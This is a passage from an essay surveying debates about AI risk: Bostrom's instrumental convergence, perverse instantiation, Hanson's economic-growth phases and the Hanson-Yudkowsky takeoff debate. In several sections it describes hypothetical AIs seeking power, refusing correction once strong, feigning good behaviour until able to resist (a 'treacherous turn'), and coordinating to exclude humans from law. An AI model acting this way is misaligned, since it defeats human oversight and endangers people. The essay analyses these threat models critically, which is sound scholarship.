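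Bostrom called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. He listed five things that would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals: preserving itself, keeping its present goals, improving its own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns because of what happens if they don't, and a machine could likewise seek power as a means to its goals without having an urge for it.

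Bostrom then gave many exceptions to the thesis. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust its promises. It might not bother to become more intelligent if it had good advisers. An agent with equally powerful rivals, or one that arrived after others had taken everything, might find expansion a waste of effort. The thesis applies most strongly to what Bostrom called a singleton, a single agency that makes the world's highest-level decisions, once it can reach other stars using few resources. Such a machine might expand even if its goal were modest. If told to make 32 paperclips, it could make them and then keep acquiring resources forever to check the count, as long as checking didn't require it to give up anything it cared about.

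These conclusions follow only for an agent that plans far ahead and pursues its goal as fully as possible. A machine whose goal extended only to the next hour, or could be met by a good enough result, would have much weaker reasons to take control.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the thesis using decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. He asked which options an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to prefer. It leaned towards options that left less to chance, preserved its desires and gave it more choices later. Gallow found no similar tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the thesis gives at best weak support to a prediction of catastrophe. Christian Tarsney was somewhat more sympathetic in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He found some truth in the claim that power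 is useful for most goals, but noted that one often cannot tell which option brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. That fits Bostrom's own exceptions and makes the third step depend heavily on the fifth.

### An AI told to make people smile

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that machines should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and should value it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In his 2006 chapter he raised the same objection to Hibbard's proposal, naming Hibbard.

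In his *Reply to AIRisk*, an indignant Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of assuming that the AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Even simple neural networks, he argued, could learn the difference. Yudkowsky quoted and rejected this complaint in his essay *Magical Categories*. He accepted that the machine could tell the faces apart but doubted that its training would make it care about the difference. A machine that learns from examples could learn any of many rules that sort those examples correctly but give different results on cases it has not been shown. A young AI cannot manufacture molecular smiley faces, so nobody would correct it for counting them as smiles. By the time it could make them, it might no longer accept correction. Asking for human approval as well would not obviously help, because the AI might then make tiny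 loudspeakers that played "Yes! Good job!"

Hibbard was right that trainers who foresee a bad solution can teach the machine to avoid it. But they would have to foresee every bad solution that matters, and the machine might be better than they are at finding others.

Bostrom's version in *Superintelligence* works even if the AI understands what a smile is. An AI with the goal "Make us smile" paralyses people's facial muscles into permanent beaming smiles. Bostrom called this "perverse instantiation", meaning that the machine satisfies the goal as written in a way its programmers would hate. If they forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. They could forbid it to affect people's brains, but a joke also works by affecting the brain. The rule would have to separate acceptable influences from unacceptable ones, a distinction the programmers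 had hoped to avoid writing down. If they change the goal from smiles to happiness, the AI implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

In an essay on the book for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, the philosopher John Danaher explained that people interpret a request to make them smile through shared biases and filters, which lead them to think of funny stories before paralysis. An AI might have no such filters. It might also fully understand what the programmers meant, but this would not protect them if its goal was to produce smiles rather than to do what they meant.

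Yudkowsky proposed making people's deeper wishes the AI's goal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* he imagined a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%, and objections would count for more than requests. If the wishes were too chaotic to work out, the AI should shut down safely or ask a programmer.

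Bostrom had suggested a simpler version of this proposal in 2003, which was to ask a superintelligence how people would judge an outcome after thinking about it for a very long time. Neither he nor Yudkowsky explained how to build a superintelligence that would answer honestly. Yudkowsky wrote that with ordinary programming the task would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", and he thought it was harder to ensure that an AI pursued the goal its makers intended than to choose the goal. Another problem was that people might still disagree however much they learned. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

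He kept the belief behind it. In *Value is Fragile* he argued that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals shaping it came reliably and in detail from human morality. Getting most human values right would not be enough. If an AI's makers gave it every human value except the dislike of boredom, the AI might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever. This claim is more debatable than the smile example, because many people would see some value in a strange civilisation whose members enjoyed their lives, even if it had lost half of what humans care about.

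### No second try

The last step of the argument is that programmers would not get their usual chance to fix mistakes after seeing what goes wrong. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to Bostrom's book for an online reading group, points out that the worst failures he describes presuppose a great deal of success, because someone must first have built an extraordinarily competent machine. Testing the machine beforehand might not help, because it could make what Bostrom called a "treacherous turn", behaving well while it is weak and stopping when it is strong enough to resist interference. Until then, it would be hard to distinguish from an AI that really shared its makers' goals.

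This step is the most empirical of the five. In 2003 Bostrom thought takeoff might last only days and the first superintelligence might have no rival. If instead many AIs improve over decades, people will see smaller failures first and can learn from them.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom agreed on nearly all of this and co-wrote the chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, but they argued differently. Bostrom defined his terms, looked for exceptions and drew cautious conclusions. He concluded in his 2012 paper that "we cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence would share human values or leave people alone. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, he said he wrote *Superintelligence* to draw attention to a risk that people should take seriously and to make some progress on it.

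Yudkowsky asked why AI builders thought their systems would be friendly, and he expected them to have no good answer. In his 2006 chapter he imagined researchers accumulating methods that worked without understanding how the whole system worked, and trusting it to be friendly anyway. He wrote that people could survive not knowing how to make an AI friendly if they knew that they didn't know. In the 2008 debate he listed an unfriendly AI as the "default case" of a very fast takeoff. Bostrom mainly argued that safety needed proof, while Yudkowsky predicted disaster unless someone did something extraordinary. Yudkowsky's claim needs much more evidence, which the two theses about possible minds cannot provide.

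Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, made a related criticism in a 2020 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to effective altruists. He said the classic arguments tend to treat an AI's abilities and its goals as separate, as if engineers might finish building an intelligent system and then give it the wrong goal. In practice, engineers usually develop both together, and an AI that keeps doing the wrong thing is not much use. The large number of possible bad goals also does not show that engineers will choose one, just as factories can reliably build working cars even though most ways of putting the parts together would not produce a car.

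Yudkowsky's side replies that car makers can look inside the engine, whereas AI developers mainly see how a system behaves, and that good behaviour in training is compatible with many different motives. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that developers cannot predict what preferences their training will produce. A critic writing for Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven and thought it rested on three open questions. Once the argument is about training, philosophers cannot settle it by themselves, so the behaviour of trained systems has to count as evidence.

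### Hanson's case for law

Hanson rejected Bostrom and Yudkowsky's assumption that the future would go well only if powerful machines had the right values. In "Two Visions of Heritage", a chapter of his published debate with Yudkowsky, he described human values as part of a long inheritance. Farmers did not live by the values of hunters, and he expected ems (emulated brains) to have different values again. For example, an em might be only mildly upset at dying if many recent copies of it were still alive. Hanson did not find these changes in values terrible. He thought future beings would respect limited property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that even a tiny share of their vast wealth would support anyone who had fallen behind.

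Hanson expanded on this in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), after a workshop where about two dozen experts had mostly agreed that robots must have the right values. He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country. They would look for a place where they could prosper and where the law protected them from theft and violence, rather than study surveys of each country's values. While robots were about as capable as people, he argued, the two could trade. Once robots were far more capable, people would have little to offer, but the law would protect their savings, as it does for retirees abroad. If the robots used the same law to settle their own disputes, they would have a reason to keep it.

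One reader asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips. Another pointed out that engineers who could make robots obey the law could presumably give them other values too. Hanson's retirees also have protection beyond the law, because their new neighbours are human and most would be horrified at the idea of killing pensioners for their savings.

Yudkowsky had already attacked both parts of Hanson's view during the debate. He asked which changes in values Hanson would regard as a disaster, and what good things would still exist in a future where almost nobody wanted them. If the answer was "nothing", he argued, Hanson had described "a universe empty of value", and people should take almost any risk to prevent it. On the law, he thought AIs could inspect one another's source code and coordinate far better than people can, so they could agree to cut humans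 out of the legal system while still respecting one another's rights. He therefore feared even a takeoff in which many AIs advanced together.

Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as he expected it to be, not as he wanted it. He also objected to Yudkowsky's alternative, a machine that would combine everyone's wishes. He argued that however fairly it did so, its builders would still be imposing their chosen method on the world, and many people would see that as an act of war. Yudkowsky compared combining everyone's wishes to dividing a pie into equal shares, which he did not think was morally the same as taking the whole pie.

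Hanson has kept to this position. In *Chalmers Reply #2* he answered the philosopher David Chalmers, who had suggested aiming for AIs that would provably keep benign values and pass them on to every AI they built. Hanson thought it safer for older generations to pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties, as they have often done. In *On Evolved Values* (2021) he argued that fixing values permanently would take a strong government over all of civilisation, which might slowly rot. In 2023 he wrote that AIs will "literally" be our descendants, and that natural selection does not favour fighting descendants because they are strange. The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) disputes this, arguing that natural selection acts on what parents pass on, and that an AI would inherit people's ideas but none of their genes.

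The LessWrong post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* partly accepts the legal argument. Its author had expected laws to protect people only while AIs were about as weak as humans, but became less sure. Stealing has drawbacks, and AIs that rob people might weaken rules they need themselves. But those drawbacks protect people only if the AIs cannot reliably distinguish humans from themselves. Human societies have often made such distinctions, enforcing property rights among their own members while taking land from outsiders.

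## Hanson's evidence from economic growth and past inventions

Hanson was willing to rely on law because he did not expect one machine to become stronger than everyone else put together. His reasons came mostly from economic history. Growth in world output has sped up dramatically a few times, and he thought machine intelligence might speed it up again, enough for the economy to double in weeks. But large populations of inventors and users had produced the earlier speed-ups, and he expected the next one to happen the same way.

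### Three phases of growth

Hanson (2008) described his method in *Outside View of Singularity*, a blog post that borrows the distinction between inside and outside views from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo. Taking an inside view means predicting from the details of the case at hand, such as its plan and obstacles, while taking an outside view means predicting from how a class of similar past cases turned out. Hanson thought that almost everyone who wrote about the Singularity took an inside view, and that people forget how quickly errors build up in a long chain of detailed reasoning.

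The similar cases Hanson chose were the rare occasions when growth became much faster and stayed that way. He announced the idea to the Extropians list in June 1998, in an email headed *Long-Run Growth Trends*, and worked it out in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000). The paper uses 54 estimates of world output over two million years, most of them by the economic historian Brad De Long. Growth is exponential when output doubles at regular intervals, and Hanson calls each such phase a "growth mode".

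Hanson tried two formulas. The first treats world output as a sum of several terms, each growing at its own constant rate. The fastest-growing term starts out too small to notice but eventually overtakes the others. The second formula combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). When *a* is 1, this is an ordinary sum. A larger *a* makes the switch between modes sharper, and an *a* near zero makes it very gradual. In his best fit, *a* was 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. He suggested that farmers competed with hunters for land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry gave farmers better tools.

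| Phase | Doubling time, sum of four terms | Doubling time, second formula | Round figure Hanson used in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 900 years |
| Early industry | 58 years | (none) | (none) |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 15 years |

The round figures come from *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's 2008 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Farming economies doubled about 280 times as fast as hunting ones (250,000 divided by 900), and industrial economies about 60 times as fast as farming ones (900 divided by 15). If the next jump is of similar size, the doubling time will fall from 15 years to between 3 and 13 weeks. The article gives "a week to a month", which does not follow from its own figures but is close to the result of starting from the earlier paper's doubling time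 of 6.3 years.

He estimated when the next growth phase would begin by counting how many times the economy had doubled in each earlier one. It doubled about nine times in the hunting era and seven times in the farming era. By 2008 it had doubled ten times in the industrial era, so a new phase seemed overdue. Animal brains had doubled in size about 16 times before humans appeared, and on that comparison the next phase would begin around 2075. In the 2000 paper, Hanson gave an example in which a new phase with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first became noticeable in 2041. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

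These numbers are imprecise because they depend on the choice of formula. The second formula, which Hanson preferred, gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which past jump the next one resembles. The sum of four terms fits the same data almost as well but gives about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years. Output doubling every four years would be extraordinary, but governments could still hold elections and pass laws between doublings. In the abstract of a later version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

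He also tested the formulas by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and predicting the next hundred years. The sum of four terms predicted 35-fold growth in output, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred formula predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the full arrival of industry too late. But industrial growth was well under way by 1900, so the test shows only that the formulas could extend a phase that had already begun. The forecast about machines requires predicting a new phase from data that precede it, which this test did not cover.

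### Why the whole economy would speed up together

Hanson did not think that an invention in one industry could start a new phase. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a large improvement in one of them improves the tractor only a little. The world economy has far more parts, so its progress should be smoother still. He pointed out that output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003 despite enormous technical change, and that no single technology had much effect on the figures. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly make the capital used in manufacturing cheaper, which made up less than 10% of the American economy.

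Human labour was the exception because wages took about two thirds of income in rich countries. A machine that could replace workers in most jobs would affect almost the whole economy. Hanson compared jobs to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. For centuries the sea had covered a few low-lying jobs at a time, and displaced workers had moved to higher ground, often at better pay. But if many jobs lay on a wide plateau at about the level of ordinary human ability, a small further rise would flood them all at once.

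He expected this to happen through whole brain emulation, since a copy of a worker's brain could do most of what the worker did. Factories could then make new workers much faster than parents can raise them, and the cost of a worker would fall as quickly as the cost of computing. Faster growth would pay for more computer research. None of this required machines to become more intelligent than people or to redesign themselves. Hanson's future was still about as strange as Yudkowsky's. Most humans might be unable to live on their wages, while those who owned land or shares became extremely rich.

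Hanson did not expect one inventor to end up owning everything. In *Outside View of Singularity*, he argued that those who start a new growth phase have gained a smaller advantage each time. Inventors no longer necessarily displace people who can copy their ideas, and trading partners share in each other's gains. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but did not pull far ahead of the rest of Western Europe, although Western Europe pulled far ahead of other regions. When the 2008 debate began, Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

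### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson opened that debate with a thought experiment about a company called UberTool, whose founders have found a set of tools that can improve one another. They ask an investor for millions and plan to improve the tools in secret, using each improved set to make a better one. They will sell almost nothing until their costs are so low that they can take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that tools have always helped people make other tools, but such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and no more than three in history had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

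The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who realised earlier than almost anyone that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart set out a plan for this in a 1962 paper and then led a skilled team that followed it for years. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and linked documents to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Hanson asked what chance a reasonable person would have given the team, at that moment, of taking over the world.

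The team did not do this. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools do not seem to have made its members radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that seeing a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need a few big ideas and also what Hanson called "thousands of small insights", which build up slowly among a large community of makers and users. One team cannot supply these by itself, however good its big ideas are. Hanson asked why a small group of AIs, or a single AI, would do better.

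Yudkowsky answered that whether a project can take over the world depends on how quickly its output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's mouse made it easier to edit a document, but it did not improve the brains of the people who designed the next mouse. Hanson replied that he could not see why an AI would gain more from its earlier successes than a team of people with good tools would.

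Engelbart's failure is good evidence against the common assumption that tools that improve tools must lead to runaway growth. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Engelbart's software never did the inventing. An AI company will need the rest of the world as much as Engelbart did if the thousands of small insights have to come from people using a product in offices and factories, but it could do without most of its customers if a large number of AIs can produce those insights by working on their own software. Engelbart's case cannot show which is true. It is also a single example, which Hanson picked because it came closest to his imaginary company, so it is weak evidence of how often such projects succeed.

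### Which past events are similar?

Yudkowsky accepted that outside views work well for some questions. Students who plan an essay in detail tend to finish it days later than they expect, and would predict better by recalling when they finished the last one. In the debate he compared such cases to drawing balls from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. For a problem with no close precedent, he recommended a "weak inside view", which means thinking through the causes and drawing only rough conclusions. One could then say that progress should speed up, but not by how much.

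One of Yudkowsky's objections was that Hanson plotted output against time, even though the time it takes to make an invention depends on the minds doing the inventing. Computer chips had improved at a regular pace while they were designed by human engineers, whose neurons always ran at the same speed. If minds that thought a million times faster took over the work, Yudkowsky saw no reason for the old timetable to hold. He wanted to plot improvement against the mental effort that produced it. He also found it odd to predict a doubling time of one month without knowing what the next big invention would be. He thought a series of drugs that each raised people's IQ by five points might shorten the doubling time to seven years, while a self-improving AI could make it far shorter than a month.

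Hanson replied that he had never said the invention made no difference. His estimate covered whatever came next, and he had not claimed that this would be an AI able to rewrite itself. This resolves the inconsistency, but it makes the forecast less useful to anyone asking about self-improving AI in particular.

Yudkowsky also objected to Hanson's list of similar cases. In the chapter "Whence Your Abstractions?" he wrote that to use one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". Deciding that these things belong together depends on a theory of what caused them, so he thought Hanson was relying on an inside view without defending it.

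Hanson denied that his list was arbitrary. He argued that people always ignore some details to concentrate on others, and that the right details depend on the question. A hammer's length and conductivity matter if the question is whether it is dangerous in a lightning storm, while its colour matters only to someone who wants to hang it on a wall. Hanson analysed sudden increases in growth using concepts from the economics of growth and innovation, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades. Yudkowsky had made up his own concepts, and few others had used them.

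Hanson also tried to test those concepts against history. Yudkowsky had said that the biggest changes come when something improves the process of invention itself, and had given writing and science as examples. Hanson took this to imply that writing and science should have caused the great speed-ups of the human era. But few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did not help them grow crops. He thought farming began when people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Yudkowsky protested that he had not meant to predict growth rates. He pointed out that a new kind of wolf might hunt better but need more food, so evolution would have improved the wolf while the number of wolves fell. Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky could not connect his ideas to the historical record, he hoped Yudkowsky could connect them to some other data.

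Hanson was right to ask for this, and Yudkowsky's reply left Yudkowsky's own theory hard to test. But economists had tested only the concepts Hanson borrowed, and not the forecast he made with them. Hanson wrote in the growth paper that nobody had formally modelled human history as a series of exponential phases before. He was also less sure of the forecast than his critics sometimes suggested. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series did not continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

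The argument resumed in 2010, when Yudkowsky complained in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* of "reference class tennis", in which each side chooses the past cases that support what it already believes. A LessWrong reader had compared the Singularity to religious prophecies of a new world, which had never come true. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a comparison, he would choose the origin of life, and conclude that people who expect things to continue roughly as before look foolish in the end. Hanson objected that he had offered many arguments besides the projection and had never tried to stop the discussion. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had read the 2008 debate as it happened, parodied this kind of argument in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). His examples were that AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle, and that it will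 be fast because it is dangerous, like a tiger.

### How well the phases fit the data

Hanson had few cases to work with. His preferred formula gives three jumps, but the first compares the growth of animal brains with the growth of human populations, which he admitted are not directly comparable. Of the other two, the earlier has thin evidence, since he had only two population estimates for dates before 10,000 BC, one for about two million years ago and one that he placed at 750,000 BC. Researchers have no direct record of what people produced in those times, so they estimate how many people were alive and assume that each lived close to subsistence.

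Hanson acknowledged in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on foragers and early farmers were poor, so he turned to archaeology. His model implied that growth had accelerated smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, without the "creative explosion" that many archaeologists had placed 50,000 years ago. He welcomed reports that hunters had made stone-pointed spears 200,000 years earlier than previously thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained objects typical of much later villages. These findings count against a sudden revolution in human behaviour, but they fit equally well with the main rival to his model, in which growth has no separate phases and gets faster as the economy grows.

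The rival idea is older than Hanson's. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population, and it reached infinity in 2026. They named Friday 13 November as the day, evidently as a joke. Population growth has instead slowed since the late 1960s. Hanson tried the same type of curve on world output and rejected it because it reached infinity in 2004 and its average error was 10%, compared with less than 2% for his own formulas.

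David Roodman revived it in a more careful form for Open Philanthropy, the funder that became the largest donor to AI safety. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) made the growth rate proportional to output raised to a power *B*, and added random shocks to represent events such as plagues. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is positive, growth keeps accelerating and output eventually becomes infinite. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC, which put the median date of infinite output at 2047. The research group AI Impacts had found a similar relationship in *Historical economic growth trends*. Roodman did not think output would literally become infinite. He thought the result showed that the world economy was less stable than it had looked for two centuries, and that output might either collapse or increase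 enormously, most plausibly because of AI.

Roodman's model underpredicts growth during the same event that inspired Hanson's model. Roodman (2020) reported in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that when he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of its simulated histories. Growth up to 1870 and 1913 was also unusually fast compared with the model's predictions, which suggests that the nineteenth century broke with the past, as Hanson had said. Since 1990, however, growth has been slower than the model predicts. Recent growth is also a problem for Hanson's model, because world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, while his preferred formula implied that the doubling time was falling towards 6.3 years.

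Ben Garfinkel, the critic of the classic AI risk arguments, doubted that the older data could support either account. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) he traced a widely used set of population figures, for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, to a single speculative paragraph in an earlier book. He found little evidence that growth had accelerated steadily before the Industrial Revolution, which might have been a single exceptional event, in which case there is no series of jumps to extend. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed in the comments that much of the data was unreliable but still preferred continuous acceleration. He argued that a model with three separate phases fits the relatively good data since 1500 badly, even though it has more numbers to adjust and so ought to fit better. Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, judged in *A note on historical economic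 growth* that the record was a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

It also matters how abrupt the past changes were. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* reports such cases only before 3000 BC, when the data are worst. The Industrial Revolution was not one of them, because slower doublings came first and gave people some warning. That supports Hanson's belief that a new phase would be visible in the economy before overwhelming it, although the Industrial Revolution is only one well-documented case.

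Some economists now question whether growth is exponential even within a phase. In *Additive Growth*, Thomas Philippon (2023) argued that productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by roughly equal steps rather than equal percentages. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found the same pattern across countries and periods, and showed that professional forecasters' predictions also fit it. Hanson's phases describe total output, which also grows when there are more people and machines, so the finding does not directly refute them, but it does suggest that better ideas alone have not produced his regular doublings. Philippon did find that the steps became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. A fourth phase in which computers could do most jobs would also differ from earlier growth because the economy could manufacture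 workers as well as develop new ideas, which no economy in the historical data could do.

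## Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution and self-improvement

Yudkowsky asked what had made brains better and what would happen if a mind could improve itself. He did not look to economic records for his main evidence, because the same kind of brain had run every recorded economy. His answer, spread over many chapters of Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate book, is an inside view that applies a causal account of how designs improve to a machine nobody had yet built.

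### Optimisation and the protected level

Yudkowsky's account begins with what he called an optimisation process, meaning anything that reliably hits a small target in a large space of possibilities. Jumbling the parts of a car at random will almost never produce a vehicle, so a process that keeps producing vehicles is powerful. The rarer its products are among all the possible arrangements, the more powerful it is. Natural selection and human intelligence are both optimisation processes, but natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complicated new organ, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interlocking parts in an afternoon.

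Evolution and human thought both improved their products while hardly changing themselves. Evolution produced dinosaurs, butterflies and cats by the same cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection. Scientists have accumulated knowledge with brains built like those of the first farmers. Yudkowsky called the part that stays the same the "protected" level. A few inventions did change it slightly. Sex changed how selection worked by mixing the genes of two parents, and writing and science changed how people think, although they did not change the brain's wiring. Yudkowsky thought even these small changes were enough to begin new epochs.

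An AI that understood its own program and could rewrite it would have no protected level of this kind. Its machine code, and ultimately the laws of physics, would still be fixed, but they would not be doing the optimising. The AI could apply whatever it learned about designing minds directly to its own.

### How one improvement leads to others

Yudkowsky expected such an AI to advance in jumps, and he described several ways this could happen. One was a cascade, in which one development leads to a different one. For example, farming produced surplus crops, which supported governments, cities and full-time specialists. It also led to regular trade, then to records of debts, and from those to writing. He thought a similar chain of changes had carried human ancestors past the other apes, without natural selection having to speed up. Human ancestors "fell up the stairs", as he put it, with each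 step making the next more likely.

In a cycle, the output of a process feeds back into the same process. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built from uranium and graphite in a Chicago squash court in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and *k* is the average number of further splits that each split causes. Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the reactor's 56th and 57th layers. While *k* was below 1, the radiation rose each time his team pulled out the control rod a little, then levelled off. On 2 December they pulled it out another twelve inches and *k* reached 1.0006. The radiation then doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down, so its behaviour with 56 layers would have been a poor guide to its behaviour with 57.

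An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier, as calculus did for physics. Yudkowsky contrasted this with imaginary animals that evolve arithmetic one case at a time. They first gain the ability to add five to things, then to add six to odd numbers, and never acquire addition in general because the special cases cover most of what they meet. Evolution finds solutions close to existing ones, while people can see why a solution works and use it elsewhere. Yudkowsky expected an especially large jump when an AI understood the field of AI well enough to rewrite its standard textbook.

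Recursion happens when an AI improves its own design. Suppose a programmer gives an AI the ordinary job of finding a better way to store and retrieve memories. If the AI's own memory uses the old method, it can install the new one and do its next job better. People cannot redesign their own brains this way. As Yudkowsky pointed out, the first person to discover Bayes's theorem did not become a perfect Bayesian reasoner.

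Hanson asked why only changes to a mind's architecture should count as recursive. He argued that whenever people learn to change something new, they gain more ways to improve everything else, but growth has very rarely sped up as a result.

### Why EURISKO and Engelbart's team ran out of steam

History has plenty of cascades and insights, but hardly any cases of recursion, and the few attempts at it stalled. Yudkowsky tried to explain why, and his simplest case was an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. A compiler that processes its own code usually speeds up only once, because the faster version makes exactly the same changes. Yudkowsky then generously assumed that a faster compiler would have time to find extra improvements. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, the second raises the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%, and the total never exceeds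 25%. Each gain is a fifth of the previous one, so *k* is 0.2.

EURISKO, the program by Douglas Lenat that Yudkowsky had cited in 1998, came closer to real self-improvement. It used rules of thumb such as "investigate extreme cases", and some of its rules could change other rules and themselves. The rule about extreme cases, for instance, became one about cases close to extremes. EURISKO designed fleets for Traveller, a science-fiction war game, and became champion without having played a human opponent before. But its improvements led to fewer and fewer further improvements, even though Lenat intervened to remove bad rules. Yudkowsky thought that access to its own workings did EURISKO little good because it lacked insight and changed its rules either blindly or by simple procedures.

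Hanson had pointed out in 1998 that Lenat himself blamed the program's lack of knowledge. Lenat then spent years building Cyc, a huge database of common sense. Hanson found his explanation plausible and complained that Yudkowsky had dismissed it without giving reasons. Yudkowsky replied by listing the titles of five of his essays. The failure of a single program is consistent with both Lenat's explanation and Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky accepted that it shows a program's ability to rewrite itself is not enough for an intelligence explosion.

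Yudkowsky used two calculations to explain the failure of Engelbart's team, Hanson's favourite precedent. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work of writing goes into dealing with the typewriter, a word processor that seemed to promise a 20% improvement would deliver only 2%, because the hard part is thinking of good sentences and arguments. The team also relied on the rest of the world for nearly all its technology. If a group creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making the group 50% more productive speeds up its progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky wrote that things might have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

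This is a good explanation, but it also applies to early AIs. An AI that does 1% of the work needed to improve itself is in much the same position as Engelbart. Yudkowsky agreed that a foom requires the AI to take over most of the processes that drive it, so his forecast depends on how suddenly that happens.

### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence that self-improvement would not stall was evolution, the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence. He argued that natural selection, which has no foresight, had worked on human ancestors in much the same way throughout. If each improvement to the brain had been far harder to find than the one before, the later stages should have taken far longer. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Human intelligence also required a brain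 only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, rather than a hundred times.

He dramatised the point in "Surprised by Brains", a dialogue between two observers who have seen evolution but never intelligence. The Believer expects the newly evolved humans to design complicated machines within centuries. The Skeptic supposes that brains might work 50% faster than evolution, and sees no reason for humans to advance far beyond chimpanzees. The Skeptic argues that the two species share 95% of their genes, so chimpanzees should be 95% as good at trading ideas. This reasoning sounds careful but turns out to be hopelessly wrong. But Yudkowsky set the dialogue at a moment when he knew that the Believer would be right. As the Skeptic points out, animals had already had brains for hundreds of millions of years, and a Believer who made the same prediction about the first fish would have been wrong.

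*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) gave a better argument, based on energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allows it to do the same thinking with 19%. If extra intelligence were of little use, natural selection should favor using the saved energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system, and brains should shrink as they became more efficient. Instead, they grew about fourfold while their internal methods improved. Yudkowsky concluded that better methods had made additional brain tissue more valuable.

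More valuable to a human ancestor, however, means more surviving children, which is not the same as more ability. If people were mainly competing to outwit one another, a slightly better brain could have been a large reproductive advantage. Yudkowsky acknowledged that selection pressure for intelligence had probably increased over the period, which could hide a rise in the difficulty of improving brains. He also noted that planets where intelligence was too hard to evolve have nobody to notice this, and that engineers will almost certainly find different things hard than evolution did. In 2008 he had called the gap between humans and chimpanzees only a "light suggestion" that general intelligence has a threshold, though he was much more confident than that about foom.

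### Hanson's test against the rest of history

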